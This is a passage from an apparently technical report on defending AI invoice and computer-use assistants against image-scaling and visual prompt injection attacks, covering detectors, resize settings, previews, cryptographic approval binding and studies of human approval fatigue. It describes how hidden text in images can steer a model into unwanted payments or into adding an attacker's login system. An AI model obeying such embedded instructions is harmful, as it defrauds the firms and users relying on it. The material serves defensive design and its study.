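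Zhao and colleagues used 30 attack images and 30 clean ones to decide how many copies had to agree and how similar their transcripts had to be. They then tested ScaleGuard on images made from different prompts.

| Test | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker doesn't adapt | 61.4% (43 of 70) | 24.3% (17 of 70) | 0 of 70 |
| Attacker adapts once | 42.5% (17 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 0 of 40 |

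ScaleGuard clearly helps, but in each test more than a third of the attacks that would have worked still got through. In the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the detector and one chance to adjust, whereas a real attacker could keep trying. Under a stricter definition of success, the rates were lower but followed the same pattern, falling from 15.7 to 5.7 per cent in the first test and from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent in the second. The second fall could be due to chance, because only seven attacks succeeded without the defence.

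A test of an invoice product would need different image sizes. In a large copy 512 pixels high, the clerk's footnote would have a type size of about 5 pixels, so the copy would lose text that she can read on her screen. The large copy should match the displayed image, and one of the small copies should have the exact dimensions of the model's input image.

ScaleGuard also looks for a mismatch in only one direction. To catch the lost deposit, the team would have to look for text that appears only in the large copy. They should compare that copy only with the model input image, not with a 64-pixel copy, because almost any invoice loses its text at that size.

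### How many false alarms to expect

No false alarms among 70 clean images sounds perfect, but 70 is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that all 70 pass is (1 − p)⁷⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 0.042

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of about 4 per cent. For a firm that processes 10,000 images, that would be some 400 alarms. The result for 40 clean images is compatible with about 7 per cent. Adding the samples together wouldn't be safe, because the 40 came from prompts that Zhao and colleagues had also used for the 70.

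When a test produces no alarms, dividing 3 by the number of clean images gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 clean images and no alarms. The team should use its own invoices, since the clean images in the study were controls matched to textured scenes.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 images are attack images. ScaleGuard rejected 40 per cent of attack images in the first test, so it would catch about 4. If it also raised 400 false alarms, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, and the staff who review them would soon expect every alarm to be false.

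At ten transcriptions per image, the same firm would also need 100,000, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long they take. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces the computation needed to detect other kinds of adversarial image by running a lightweight consistency check first, so that most clean images skip the more demanding step. A team could put Decamouflage's comparison before ScaleGuard in the same way, but any hybrid image that passed the comparison would then skip ScaleGuard, which is designed to catch it.

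### What a passed test does not show

A pass applies only to the combination of app version, model, settings and document size that the team tested. The team can keep the ladder, the striped page and the made-up invoice as test files and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a provider may change its service without changing the model's name.

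If the detectors raise no alarm, that is weaker evidence than a clean result from comparing the two images, because it shows only that the image didn't resemble the attacks the detectors were designed to find. It also doesn't rule out an instruction in plain view, which would be the same in both copies.

A pass also doesn't show that the model will notice text it can read. Vohra and Xu asked two Claude models 601 questions about small details in photographs. Even on the 304 photographs that the models received at full size, their accuracy rose by 5 to 12 percentage points when the researchers added enlarged sections. The test with the made-up invoice therefore also needs to check whether the assistant deducts the deposit before it proposes a payment.

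## Refusing large images, sharing one copy or showing a preview

Once a test shows that the clerk can read a deposit and the assistant can't, the team can send the assistant a larger image or show the clerk the assistant's smaller one. It can also refuse files that are too large to reach the model at full size, or leave both images alone and add a preview of the assistant's copy.

### Limiting the upload

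Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If every accepted image fits the model's limits, no later stage needs to shrink it, so an image-scaling attack has no resize to exploit. The limit is easy to program because Anthropic publishes a function that works out whether an image fits.

The drawback is that the clerk may have to lower her scanner's setting. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts an A4 page at full size up to about 196 DPI. At 200 DPI, the page measures 1654 × 2339 pixels and needs 5,040 visual tokens, just over the limit of 4,784. If her scanner offers only 150, 200 and 300 DPI, she has to use 150. She and the assistant then see the same page, but the footnote's type is only 17 pixels high. If the team had accepted the 300-DPI scan and let Anthropic shrink it, the assistant would have received type 22 pixels high.

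The clerk also can't rescan a picture a supplier emailed. If the upload form refuses it, she will probably shrink it with whatever program she has. That is better than silent downscaling because she knows the file is smaller and can open it, but nothing prompts her to read it again. If the form shrinks the file without telling her, the original problem returns.

### Settings that reject an image instead of shrinking it

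Providers can enforce a limit too. In Anthropic's API, a developer can mark an image with `"oversized_image": "error"`. The API then rejects the request if it would have to shrink that image, and reports the largest size that fits. If the request names several models, the image has to fit all of them.

| Setting | What the API does with a large image | What the setting leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
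| Anthropic, `"downsize"` (default) | Shrinks it | All resizing |
| Anthropic, `"error"` | Rejects the request | PDF pages, unmarked images, earlier resizing |
| Anthropic's current computer-use and browser-use toolsets | Rejects the screenshot | Resizing by the developer's application |
| GPT-6 Astra, original or auto | Shrinks it only if a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, then rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches | Earlier resizing, a change of model |
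| GPT-6 Astra, high or low | Shrinks it | All resizing |

Anthropic's `"error"` setting applies to one image at a time. A developer can use it for an invoice and not for a company logo, but if a colleague later adds a second way to upload invoices and forgets the setting, the API will shrink those invoices without warning.

Rejecting a large image helps only if the program responds to the rejection properly. In Anthropic's example, the error message for a 1920 × 1080 screenshot suggests either scaling the image to 1456 × 819 or changing the setting to `"downsize"`. Changing the setting brings back silent downscaling. Scaling the image does too, if the program shrinks and resends it in the background while the clerk's screen still shows the original. The team should have the program replace the displayed image whenever it replaces the one it sends.

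Because oversized screenshots are rejected, the developer's own application has to resize them. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* includes sample code for this, which limits the longer side to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. It reduces a 4K screenshot to 1429 × 804 pixels, although Claude Opus 5.5 would accept 2576 × 1449. The footnote's type is then 12 pixels high instead of the 22 it would be at the larger size, and no error appears because the smaller copy is well within the limit. Anthropic lists the rejection of screenshots as a change from the previous version of the tool, so a team still using that version can't rely on it.

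OpenAI's "original" setting handles large images differently depending on the model. On GPT-6 Astra, the API rejects an A4 page scanned at 600 DPI. On GPT-5.5, the setting allows at most 10,000 patches, so the API shrinks the same page to roughly 2,700 × 3,800 pixels without reporting an error. OpenAI's guide lists no option to return an error instead of resizing. A team can check the resized dimensions in advance with OpenAI's cost calculator.

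The `"error"` setting doesn't cover PDF pages. A team can convert the pages to images itself and apply the setting to those. It then knows the images' size, but Anthropic no longer extracts each page's text and sends it along, so the team has to do that itself if it wants the model to have the text.

The Claude app processes only the text of PDFs with 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*. If the clerk combined 120 scanned invoices into one file, she would see 120 pages, but the assistant would receive no images of them.

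### Paying for full size

GPT-6 Astra can take the clerk's scan whole, but Claude Opus 5.5 would need the team to cut the page into smaller pieces. Three strips, each 2,480 pixels wide and about 1,170 high, would fit within its limits. The strips should overlap slightly so that every line of text appears whole in at least one of them, and the overlap adds a little to the cost.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's price as $10. The clerk's invoice would therefore cost:

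| What the model receives | Tokens per page | Cost per thousand pages | Height of 8-point type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 924 × 1307 copy | 1,551 | $6.20 | 12 pixels |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 1623 × 2296 copy | 4,756 | $19.02 | 22 pixels |
| Claude Opus 5.5, three full-size strips | 11,214 | $44.86 | 33 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 2,974 | $29.74 | 18 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 10,296 | $102.96 | 33 pixels |

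The savings from sending a smaller copy are hard to justify for payments. Sending Claude Opus 5.5 the 924-pixel copy instead of the 1623-pixel one saves 1.3 cents a page, or about $12,800 on a million pages. About ten overpayments of €1,200 would cancel those savings.

Image size matters more to the budget of an agent that works from screenshots, because the agent may resend all its earlier screenshots with each request. If it takes 50 screenshots, one per request, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 images. Anthropic puts the cost of 4K images on Claude Opus 5.5 at about $19.14 per thousand, and copies shrunk to 1456 × 819 would cost $6.24 per thousand. The 1,275 images would therefore cost about $24 at the larger size and $8 at the smaller one, before any discount for caching earlier input.

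Sending full-size images also doesn't guarantee that the clerk sees what the assistant reads. The footnote is still illegible in the 600-pixel preview pane, so an attacker could hide an instruction from her by printing it small. The team has to enlarge the displayed image as well, or it will reverse the original mismatch instead of fixing it.

### One copy for the screen and the model

The team could instead shrink the scan once, to 1623 × 2296 pixels, then send that copy to Claude and show it to the clerk. This uses no more tokens than letting Anthropic shrink the page. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* already recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them, though the purpose there is to make clicks more accurate.

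If the clerk and the assistant share one copy, she can see when shrinking has made the footnote unreadable for the assistant. Sharing also exposes an image-scaling attack aimed at that resize, because the hidden content appears on her screen too. Marking the copy with `"error"` prevents a later mismatch, because the API will reject the copy if someone switches to a model with a smaller limit.

Even a shared file can look different on the screen. In a 600-pixel preview pane, the browser shrinks the copy again, and the footnote is as hard to read as before. The product should open the page at its actual size, with one image pixel for each screen pixel. The page is 1,623 pixels wide, so it fits across an ordinary 1920 × 1080 monitor, but the clerk has to scroll through two or three screens to read it all.

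A person and the model can also read the same pixels differently. The person may make out a faint figure that the model misreads, so the team still needs to test the model with images at the size it sends. The team should keep the source image for its records and for the clerk to consult when the copy is unclear. The screen needs to label the two images clearly, or the clerk may read the footnote in the source image and assume that the model received it.

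An agent that uses a virtual desktop can avoid resizing screenshots if the desktop is small enough. Anthropic recommends 1024 × 768 or 1280 × 720 pixels for general desktop tasks, and every Claude model accepts both sizes without resizing. An agent that works on a person's own computer doesn't have this choice. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, captures a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen at 3456 × 2234 pixels and shrinks every screenshot automatically, so a person watching the agent sees a sharper screen than the model.

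### Choosing the resampling filter

A team that makes its own copy also chooses the filter. The obvious candidate is area averaging, which weights pixels equally. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues claimed that their defence prevents every variant of the image-scaling attack, even when the attacker knows about it, but Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable filter.

The two positions can be reconciled. Quiring and colleagues address attacks that exploit unequal pixel weights. Equal weights remove that weakness, but they don't stop a hybrid image, whose hidden word survives averaging. Choosing a filter also protects only the team's own resizes, because the team doesn't control how the provider shrinks images. If the team uses area averaging to make a copy that already fits the model's limits, the provider doesn't need to shrink it, so the provider's unknown filter no longer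 matters.

Area averaging is slower. It also blocks an attack without revealing that anyone attempted one, as Quiring and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper. A firm might want to know that a supplier's invoice contained a hidden picture, even if the picture never reached the model.

Software can also prevent attacks by applying median repair to every image before shrinking it. Kim and colleagues object that this degrades the image, which is a serious problem for invoices. In a group of four pixels with the values 200, 200, 0 and 200, the median of the black pixel's neighbours is 200, so the repair removes the black pixel whether an attacker planted it or it was a decimal point. Area averaging would at least leave a grey trace of it.

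### What a preview has to show

For products that do shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user a preview of what the model receives, including in command-line and API tools. Unlike sharing one copy, a preview lets the clerk keep her sharp page and see the assistant's version beside it. But an inaccurate preview could be worse than none, because it would wrongly reassure her that the assistant had received the footnote.

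The preview has to be made from the model input image itself. If a developer instead makes it from the source image at a different size to suit the screen, which might be easier, the preview may not show a hidden picture such as Lohn's shark.

A thumbnail can be just as misleading. In a preview 200 pixels wide, the footnote's type is less than 3 pixels high and looks like a faint grey line. It would look much the same whether the footnote in the assistant's copy was sharp, blurred or worded differently. The clerk needs to be able to open the assistant's copy at its actual size and move around it.

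A smaller problem is that browsers usually smooth a preview when they enlarge it, which can make rough letters look cleaner than they are in the model's copy. The blur may also look more like bad focus than lost text. An auditor can avoid this by enlarging the preview by a whole-number factor with nearest-neighbour scaling, which shows each pixel as a square.

The team also can't make an exact preview if it doesn't know which filter the resize uses. In that case, it should label the preview on the screen as an estimate. This is another reason for the team to shrink images itself.

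Agents make previews much harder to use. Most Claude models accept up to 600 images in one API request. If an agent takes 200 screenshots before proposing a payment, a person would need about 33 minutes to review them at ten seconds each. Showing only the latest screenshot would save time, but the payment amount may have come from an earlier one, which the model can still access unless the application has removed it.

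Some of those images may be close-ups. Anthropic's current computer-use toolset has a zoom action, on by default, that lets the model request part of the screen at full resolution, so an agent that can't read a footnote in a reduced screenshot can zoom in on it. Each close-up is another image the model receives. A preview that showed only the reduced screenshot would make it look as if the assistant had missed a footnote it had read, or would leave out tiny text that was legible only in the close-up.

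### Whether people look

Even a perfect preview only helps if someone reads it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read or test the code themselves and knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects.

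They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect got through. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those 43 tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect. A preview that looks normal at a glance could easily have the same effect as a passed check, especially if the clerk has just read the real invoice and knows what it should contain.

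Explicit warnings seem more promising. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed and a comment explained the problem, but the extra care may not have lasted. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If clerks behave similarly, a warning beside the affected invoice would help more than a general notice when they log in. It could say that the assistant received the page at 37 per cent of its width and that small print may be unreadable.

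*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they oversaw the agent. However, they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. A preview panel would give supervisors a third thing to watch.

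Neither study tested image previews, and reviewing code is harder than checking an invoice for a missing line. The volunteers in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* read text in small images accurately, but they were asked to type it out, whereas an approver only has to press a button. A team can test its own product by adding some made-up invoices with previews that lack the footnote and counting how many clerks notice before they approve the payment.

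### Text that is in both images

All these remedies address differences between two images, so they can't help when both contain the same text and the person doesn't see it. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports on research by the security company DeepKeep into instructions hidden in images, including white text on a white background. DeepKeep says GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible. In one test, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website. Instructions in an image led it to also add a login system, with administrator credentials that gave the attacker access.

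These are a vendor's claims in the trade press, and the article gives no success rates, but the basic mechanism is plausible. Text that exactly matched its background would be unreadable even to a model, so "white on white" must mean a slightly different white. A person may not notice a difference of a few steps on a scale of 255, but a model receives the pixel values as numbers. Because no resizing is involved, limiting uploads, sending full-size images and sharing one copy would all still pass the text to the model, and a preview would show the clerk what looks like a blank margin.

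Stretching the contrast can reveal text that is nearly the same shade as the paper. Suppose the paper has a pixel value of 255 and the letters 250. If the software spreads the range from 245 to 255 across the whole scale, the paper stays white and the letters become mid-grey, at about 128. In a real scan, it also brings out dust, creases and the grain of the paper, so it suits an auditor or an automatic check better than a clerk with fifty invoices to approve. It would also miss text hidden in other ways, such as in a busy photograph.

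A PDF can contain text that is visible in neither the image on the approval screen nor the one the model receives. If the letters are exactly the same white as the page, adjusting the contrast won't reveal them, but software that extracts the text may still pass it to the model. The team should therefore show the extracted text alongside the page, or send the model only images.

In DeepKeep's scenario, the model also fetched the image itself, from a public repository the developer had pointed it to, so an upload limit or a preview in the upload form wouldn't have applied. Broader protection against prompt injection, such as asking the user to approve sensitive tool calls, could still help, and Trail of Bits ranks it above the image remedies.

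### A choice for the invoice

A shared copy is the best choice for an invoice assistant that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. The product should accept the clerk's 300-DPI scan, shrink it to 1623 × 2296 pixels with area averaging, and use the result for both the screen and the model. It should turn PDF pages into images first and treat them the same way. The screen should open the copy at its actual size, with the original one click away and clearly labelled.

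The team should mark every copy with `"error"`, and if a copy is rejected, the process should stop until the clerk has seen a new one. The whole arrangement costs about 1.9 cents a page in image tokens, the same as letting Anthropic shrink the scan unseen. If tests on real invoices show that the assistant misreads figures at this size, the team should switch to three full-size strips and show the clerk the full-size page. That would cost another 2.6 cents a page, very little compared with a €1,200 deposit.

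## Tying the approval to the image and to the action

The clerk can approve the wrong payment even if she and the assistant share one copy of the invoice and can both read its footnote. The assistant might find the deposit and fail to subtract it. It might take the account number from another supplier's invoice, or tell her it will pay €3,600 and then put 4800 in the tool call. Comparing images won't reveal these mistakes because none of them changes the image. Her approval has to cover the payment itself, and the software has to send exactly the payment she approved.

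### Asking before an image can trigger a payment

Trail of Bits argues that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. The rule applies whether the text is in plain view, is written in nearly white letters or appears only when the image is shrunk. Requiring confirmation would have interrupted the calendar leak in Gemini CLI.

An invoice assistant needs such a confirmation for almost every payment. When the clerk types "pay this invoice", she doesn't give an amount or an account, so the assistant takes both from text in an image. The assistant can look up a due date without asking, because that moves no money.

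Trail of Bits doesn't specify what the confirmation should contain. A prompt that read "Allow payment tool?" would be explicit, but the clerk could approve it without learning the amount. Digital signatures and bank payments had the same problem long before AI agents did, and the solutions developed for them are more exact.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is calculated from a file's exact bytes, but the signer sees only what software draws on the screen from those bytes. If the drawing differs from the file, the signature is valid for a document the signer never saw. The principle "what you see is what you sign" therefore requires the screen to show exactly what the signature covers. Xiao and colleagues imagined a contract that two parties read differently in two browsers, which would violate this principle.

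*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that the principle fails when whoever controls the display benefits from a mismatch. The usual remedy is a trusted path, in which software that this party can't alter draws the screen. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have their own displays for this reason.

An AI agent must not be able to control what the approval screen shows. Agents often ask for approval in a chat window, in words they generate themselves. An agent that has misread an invoice will probably repeat the mistake when it describes the payment, and one that has followed a hidden instruction may leave out the detail the approver most needs to see.

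### Dynamic linking

EU payment law applies a similar principle to online payments through a rule known as dynamic linking. The rule is Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which took effect for most purposes on 14 September 2019. It covers payments that require strong customer authentication, where payers prove their identity in at least two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone.

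The article, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. The provider may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate the code. If the clerk authorises €3,600 and some later step changes the amount to €4,800, her code no longer works. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

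A payee's name is not always enough to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority (EBA) considered batches of payments in which each payee is identified by an international bank account number (IBAN). The payment provider must link the authentication code to every IBAN, and changing, adding or deleting one invalidates the code. Approval of an agent's payment should likewise cover both the account and the supplier's name.

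The rule for batches is also weaker because Article 5 ties the code to the batch's total and its payees but doesn't mention the individual amounts. According to the EBA, the payer should be able to check the list of payees if they wish. A clerk who authorises fifty invoices at once might see only a total of €90,000, in which an overpayment of €1,200 is easy to miss. An agent's approval screen should therefore list every amount.

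Dynamic linking also wouldn't prevent the error caused by the lost footnote. If the assistant proposes €4,800 and the clerk authorises it, she has seen the amount and the payee, and neither changes afterwards. The payment meets every requirement of Article 5, although the supplier is owed €3,600, because the law doesn't require her approval to be linked to the invoice.

### Two designs for agents

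*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents that operate a web browser. A web page's owner can give a button any label, so the label is poor evidence of what the button does. Just before the agent submits a form, the paper's software reads the form itself and extracts the type of action, the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload. It shows these on a card in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter, with Deny as the default.

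The card also shows whether the details came from the user's instruction or from the page. If the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, the card shows a warning. Once the user approves, the software records the recipient and the amount and compares them with the request that leaves the browser. If either has changed, it stops the action and asks for approval again.

Kodathala and colleagues extend the approval to the whole tool call, an approach they call effect binding. Every call that needs approval goes through a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. It works in these steps:

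1. The gateway writes the call in a fixed format and stores it.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the stored call. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the call produces a different one.
3. It draws the approval card from the stored call and displays it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate, folded section marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the hash, using a passkey, a cryptographic key kept on the device.
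5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway refuses.

The fixed format uses named fields to keep different actions from producing the same hash. If the software only joined the values together, an amount of 4800 with invoice number 123 would produce the same text, and therefore the same hash, as an amount of 480 with invoice number 0123.

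| | Verifiable Action Card | Effect binding |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Action, site, recipient, amount, and where the details came from | Every argument, with all recipients and accounts in the title |
| What the approval fixes | Recipient and amount | The whole call, for one use and a limited time |
| Who approved in the tests | A simulated person | Simulated people and 15 language models |
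| Attack success with text from the page or agent | 72% | 54% |
| Attack success with the trusted card | 0% | 3% |

The last two rows can't be used to compare the designs, because the tests and the simulated people differed. Irshad and colleagues ran 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 without, on several models, and two models account for most of the 293 trials. The card barely reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, which was 78 per cent with the card and 80 per cent without any confirmation. But the simulated person refused every action that carried a warning, so the zero shows that the software flagged the attacks and doesn't show how often a real person would heed the warning.

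The warning rule also works poorly for invoices. Since "pay this invoice" mentions no recipient or amount, every invoice payment would trigger the warning, and the simulated person would refuse them all. In the legitimate tests, any outside recipient or amount came from the user's own instruction. It would be better for a builder to check the account against the firm's supplier register and the amount against the purchase order, and show the warning only for payments that don't match.

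The 3 per cent for effect binding assumes an approver who compares the entire card with the task. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated one who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. For that approver, the trusted card made no difference, and attacks still succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 per cent. The 15 language models did better, refusing 98 per cent of attacks when they saw the card and 30 per cent when they saw only the agent's description. When they saw the card, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

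For a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details, attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6 per cent of the time when it showed the full card. Showing the full card on a phone instead of the user's own computer made no measurable difference. The tests didn't include tampering with the computer's display, so they can't show that a phone is unnecessary, but a small firm could reasonably start without one.

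### An approval screen for the invoice

Neither design ties the approval to the image an agent took its figures from. The invoice product can do that by adding the image to the record the clerk approves. The screen below assumes the shared copy from the previous section, and its supplier, Brandt Papier, is invented.

| Line on the screen | Where the software gets it | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
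| Pay to: Brandt Papier | The tool call | The wrong supplier |
| Account: ending 4471, matches supplier register | The tool call and the register | A familiar name with an unfamiliar account |
| Amount: €4,800.00 | The tool call | A difference between what the assistant told the clerk and what it will pay |
| Picture of the printed total | The region the model reports, cut from the model input image | A misread digit, or a figure from the wrong line |
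| Deductions found by the assistant: none | The model's answer, labelled as such | A deposit or credit that the model missed |
| Image received: 1623 × 2296 pixels, 65% of the scan's width | The image saved from the request | An unexpected resize |
| Image fingerprint: 3f9a…c07e | A hash of the same saved image | A replaced or altered image |

The approval screen must take the payee, account and amount from the tool call, because the payment system will act on that call. A line that the assistant wrote for the clerk could differ from the call, and either could be wrong. The clerk should be able to see the full account number with one click, but software should match it against the register.

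The picture of the total lets the clerk check the amount without searching the page. It has to be cut from the model input image so that it shows the total the model received, even if that total is false. The crafted invoice's total changes from €4,800 to €8,400 when the image is shrunk, so a picture cut from the source image would show €4,800 beside a proposed payment of €8,400. The clerk would probably assume that the assistant had misread the invoice.

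The position of the total comes from the model, which may be wrong about it. If the picture shows a date or a blank margin, the clerk can't tell whether the model read the wrong line or the program converted the coordinates incorrectly. Either way, she should open the page before approving.

In the clerk's case, however, the picture of the total makes matters worse. The picture and the amount line both show €4,800, which looks like proof, but the footnote is elsewhere on the page. The deductions line is meant to counter this by turning an omission into a statement she can check. If the page mentions a deposit, "None" is wrong. Clicking on the line should open the page at its actual size. She still has to look, so for large payments the product could require her to open the page before the Approve button works.

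She can learn little from the image size alone, but the software can compare it with the expected size and block the payment if they differ. The request still needs the `"error"` setting, because otherwise the provider could shrink the image after the software has measured it.

The fingerprint is also for software and auditors. SHA-256, the hash that Kodathala and colleagues use, is usually written as 64 characters, which no clerk should have to compare. The software computes the hash from the exact bytes in the request and checks it against the file on the clerk's screen. Saving the picture in another format changes the bytes and therefore the hash, so the product must display the file it sent, without converting it. If the assistant used several images, such as close-ups, the record needs a fingerprint for each.

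When the clerk presses Approve, the software hashes the tool call, the image size and the image fingerprint together as one record:

approval hash = SHA-256(tool call, image size, image fingerprint)

The user's approval is valid only for the hash computed from the assistant's call and the image. If the assistant changes the amount or rereads the invoice from a different copy, the product has to ask her again. Months later, an auditor can recompute the hash from the stored call and image to confirm that they are the ones she approved. A matching hash doesn't prove that the assistant read the image correctly or that the user looked at it.

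### When people approve by habit

One objection is that the clerk will press Approve whatever the screen contains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. But most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful user would also approve most of them. People's responses to dangerous commands are a better test of whether they check what they approve.

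Anthropic had a research vendor run that test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, the refusal rate is low enough that a builder shouldn't rely on a long series of prompts. An automated reviewer won't recover the lost footnote either if it checks the payment against the same reduced image.

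*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work as well as habit, and warns against reading them as growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

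People do not approve everything, though, when a prompt tells them what will happen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Among the 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action, 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the excessive ones went ahead. They let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight 88 per cent of the time, but let it post publicly about the trip only 21 per cent of the time. Still, letting 40 per cent of excessive actions through is far too many for payments.

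### Fewer and more specific confirmations

The usual reply to the objection is that products should ask less often and more precisely. The evidence for precision is fairly good. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the share of unsafe actions that people approved fell as the screen told them more:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
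|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In one scenario close to the clerk's work, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from supplier invoices, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows. The best screen showed this fact just above the buttons and let the reviewer open the events behind it. For an invoice payment, the equivalent line might read "Pays the full printed total, with no deduction for deposits".

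The gain from the last step is uncertain. With 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Moving from the barest screen to the best one would also add about 14 minutes to a day of fifty invoices.

The evidence for asking less often is weaker. In the simulated day, another group set rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. These participants approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their own rules determined which prompts they saw, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the group also blocked fewer excessive actions overall. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so few of the rules decided anything in advance. Where they had chosen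 "never", the system blocked all 31 excessive actions without relying on anyone's attention.

The invoice product can use firm rules in the same way. It can refuse any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register, any payment with a mismatched image fingerprint and any second payment of the same invoice. Catching these cases then doesn't depend on a tired clerk. The clerk confirms each payment once and doesn't have to approve opening a file or reading a page.

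Standing approvals would reduce the number further, but they suit invoices poorly. Kodathala and colleagues let simulated users tick "allow similar", which approved later calls to the same recipient up to a limit. In one scenario, the option raised the attack success rate against a careless approver from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless approval also covered later calls. Every invoice can have its own footnote, and a standing approval for Brandt Papier would let the assistant pay the €4,800 without anyone opening the page.

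## Judging whether consent was informed and oversight real

When a firm discovers an overpayment, its log shows that the clerk pressed Approve, but not what she knew at the time. Doctors, philosophers and judges have argued about a similar problem for decades, because a patient's signature on a form proves little about what the patient understood. Much of their reasoning applies to an approval screen, but a patient consents to something done to her own body, while the clerk approves a payment from her employer's money. If the clerk was badly informed, the firm has lost a safeguard it was relying on.

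### Which conditions a mismatch defeats

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, give the usual conditions for informed consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. In their own fuller list, consent has two parts, deciding in favour of a plan and authorising somebody to carry it out. The table applies the conditions to an invoice with a footnote that became illegible when the image was shrunk, and to one with hidden text that only the model received.

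| Condition | Footnote lost by accident | Hidden text from an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Met. The clerk can read an invoice and knows her job | Met |
| Voluntariness | Met. Nobody forced her | Doubtful, because the attacker steered the result |
| Disclosure | Not met. Nobody told her that the assistant had a smaller copy | Not met |
| Understanding | Partly met. She knows the amount and payee, but believes the assistant read her page | Partly met, for the same reason |
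| Authorisation | Disputed | Disputed |

When an attacker hides text in an invoice, it is doubtful that the clerk's approval is voluntary. Beauchamp and Faden require an agreement free of influences that "engineer the outcome", and the hidden text is meant to do that, even though the clerk feels no pressure.

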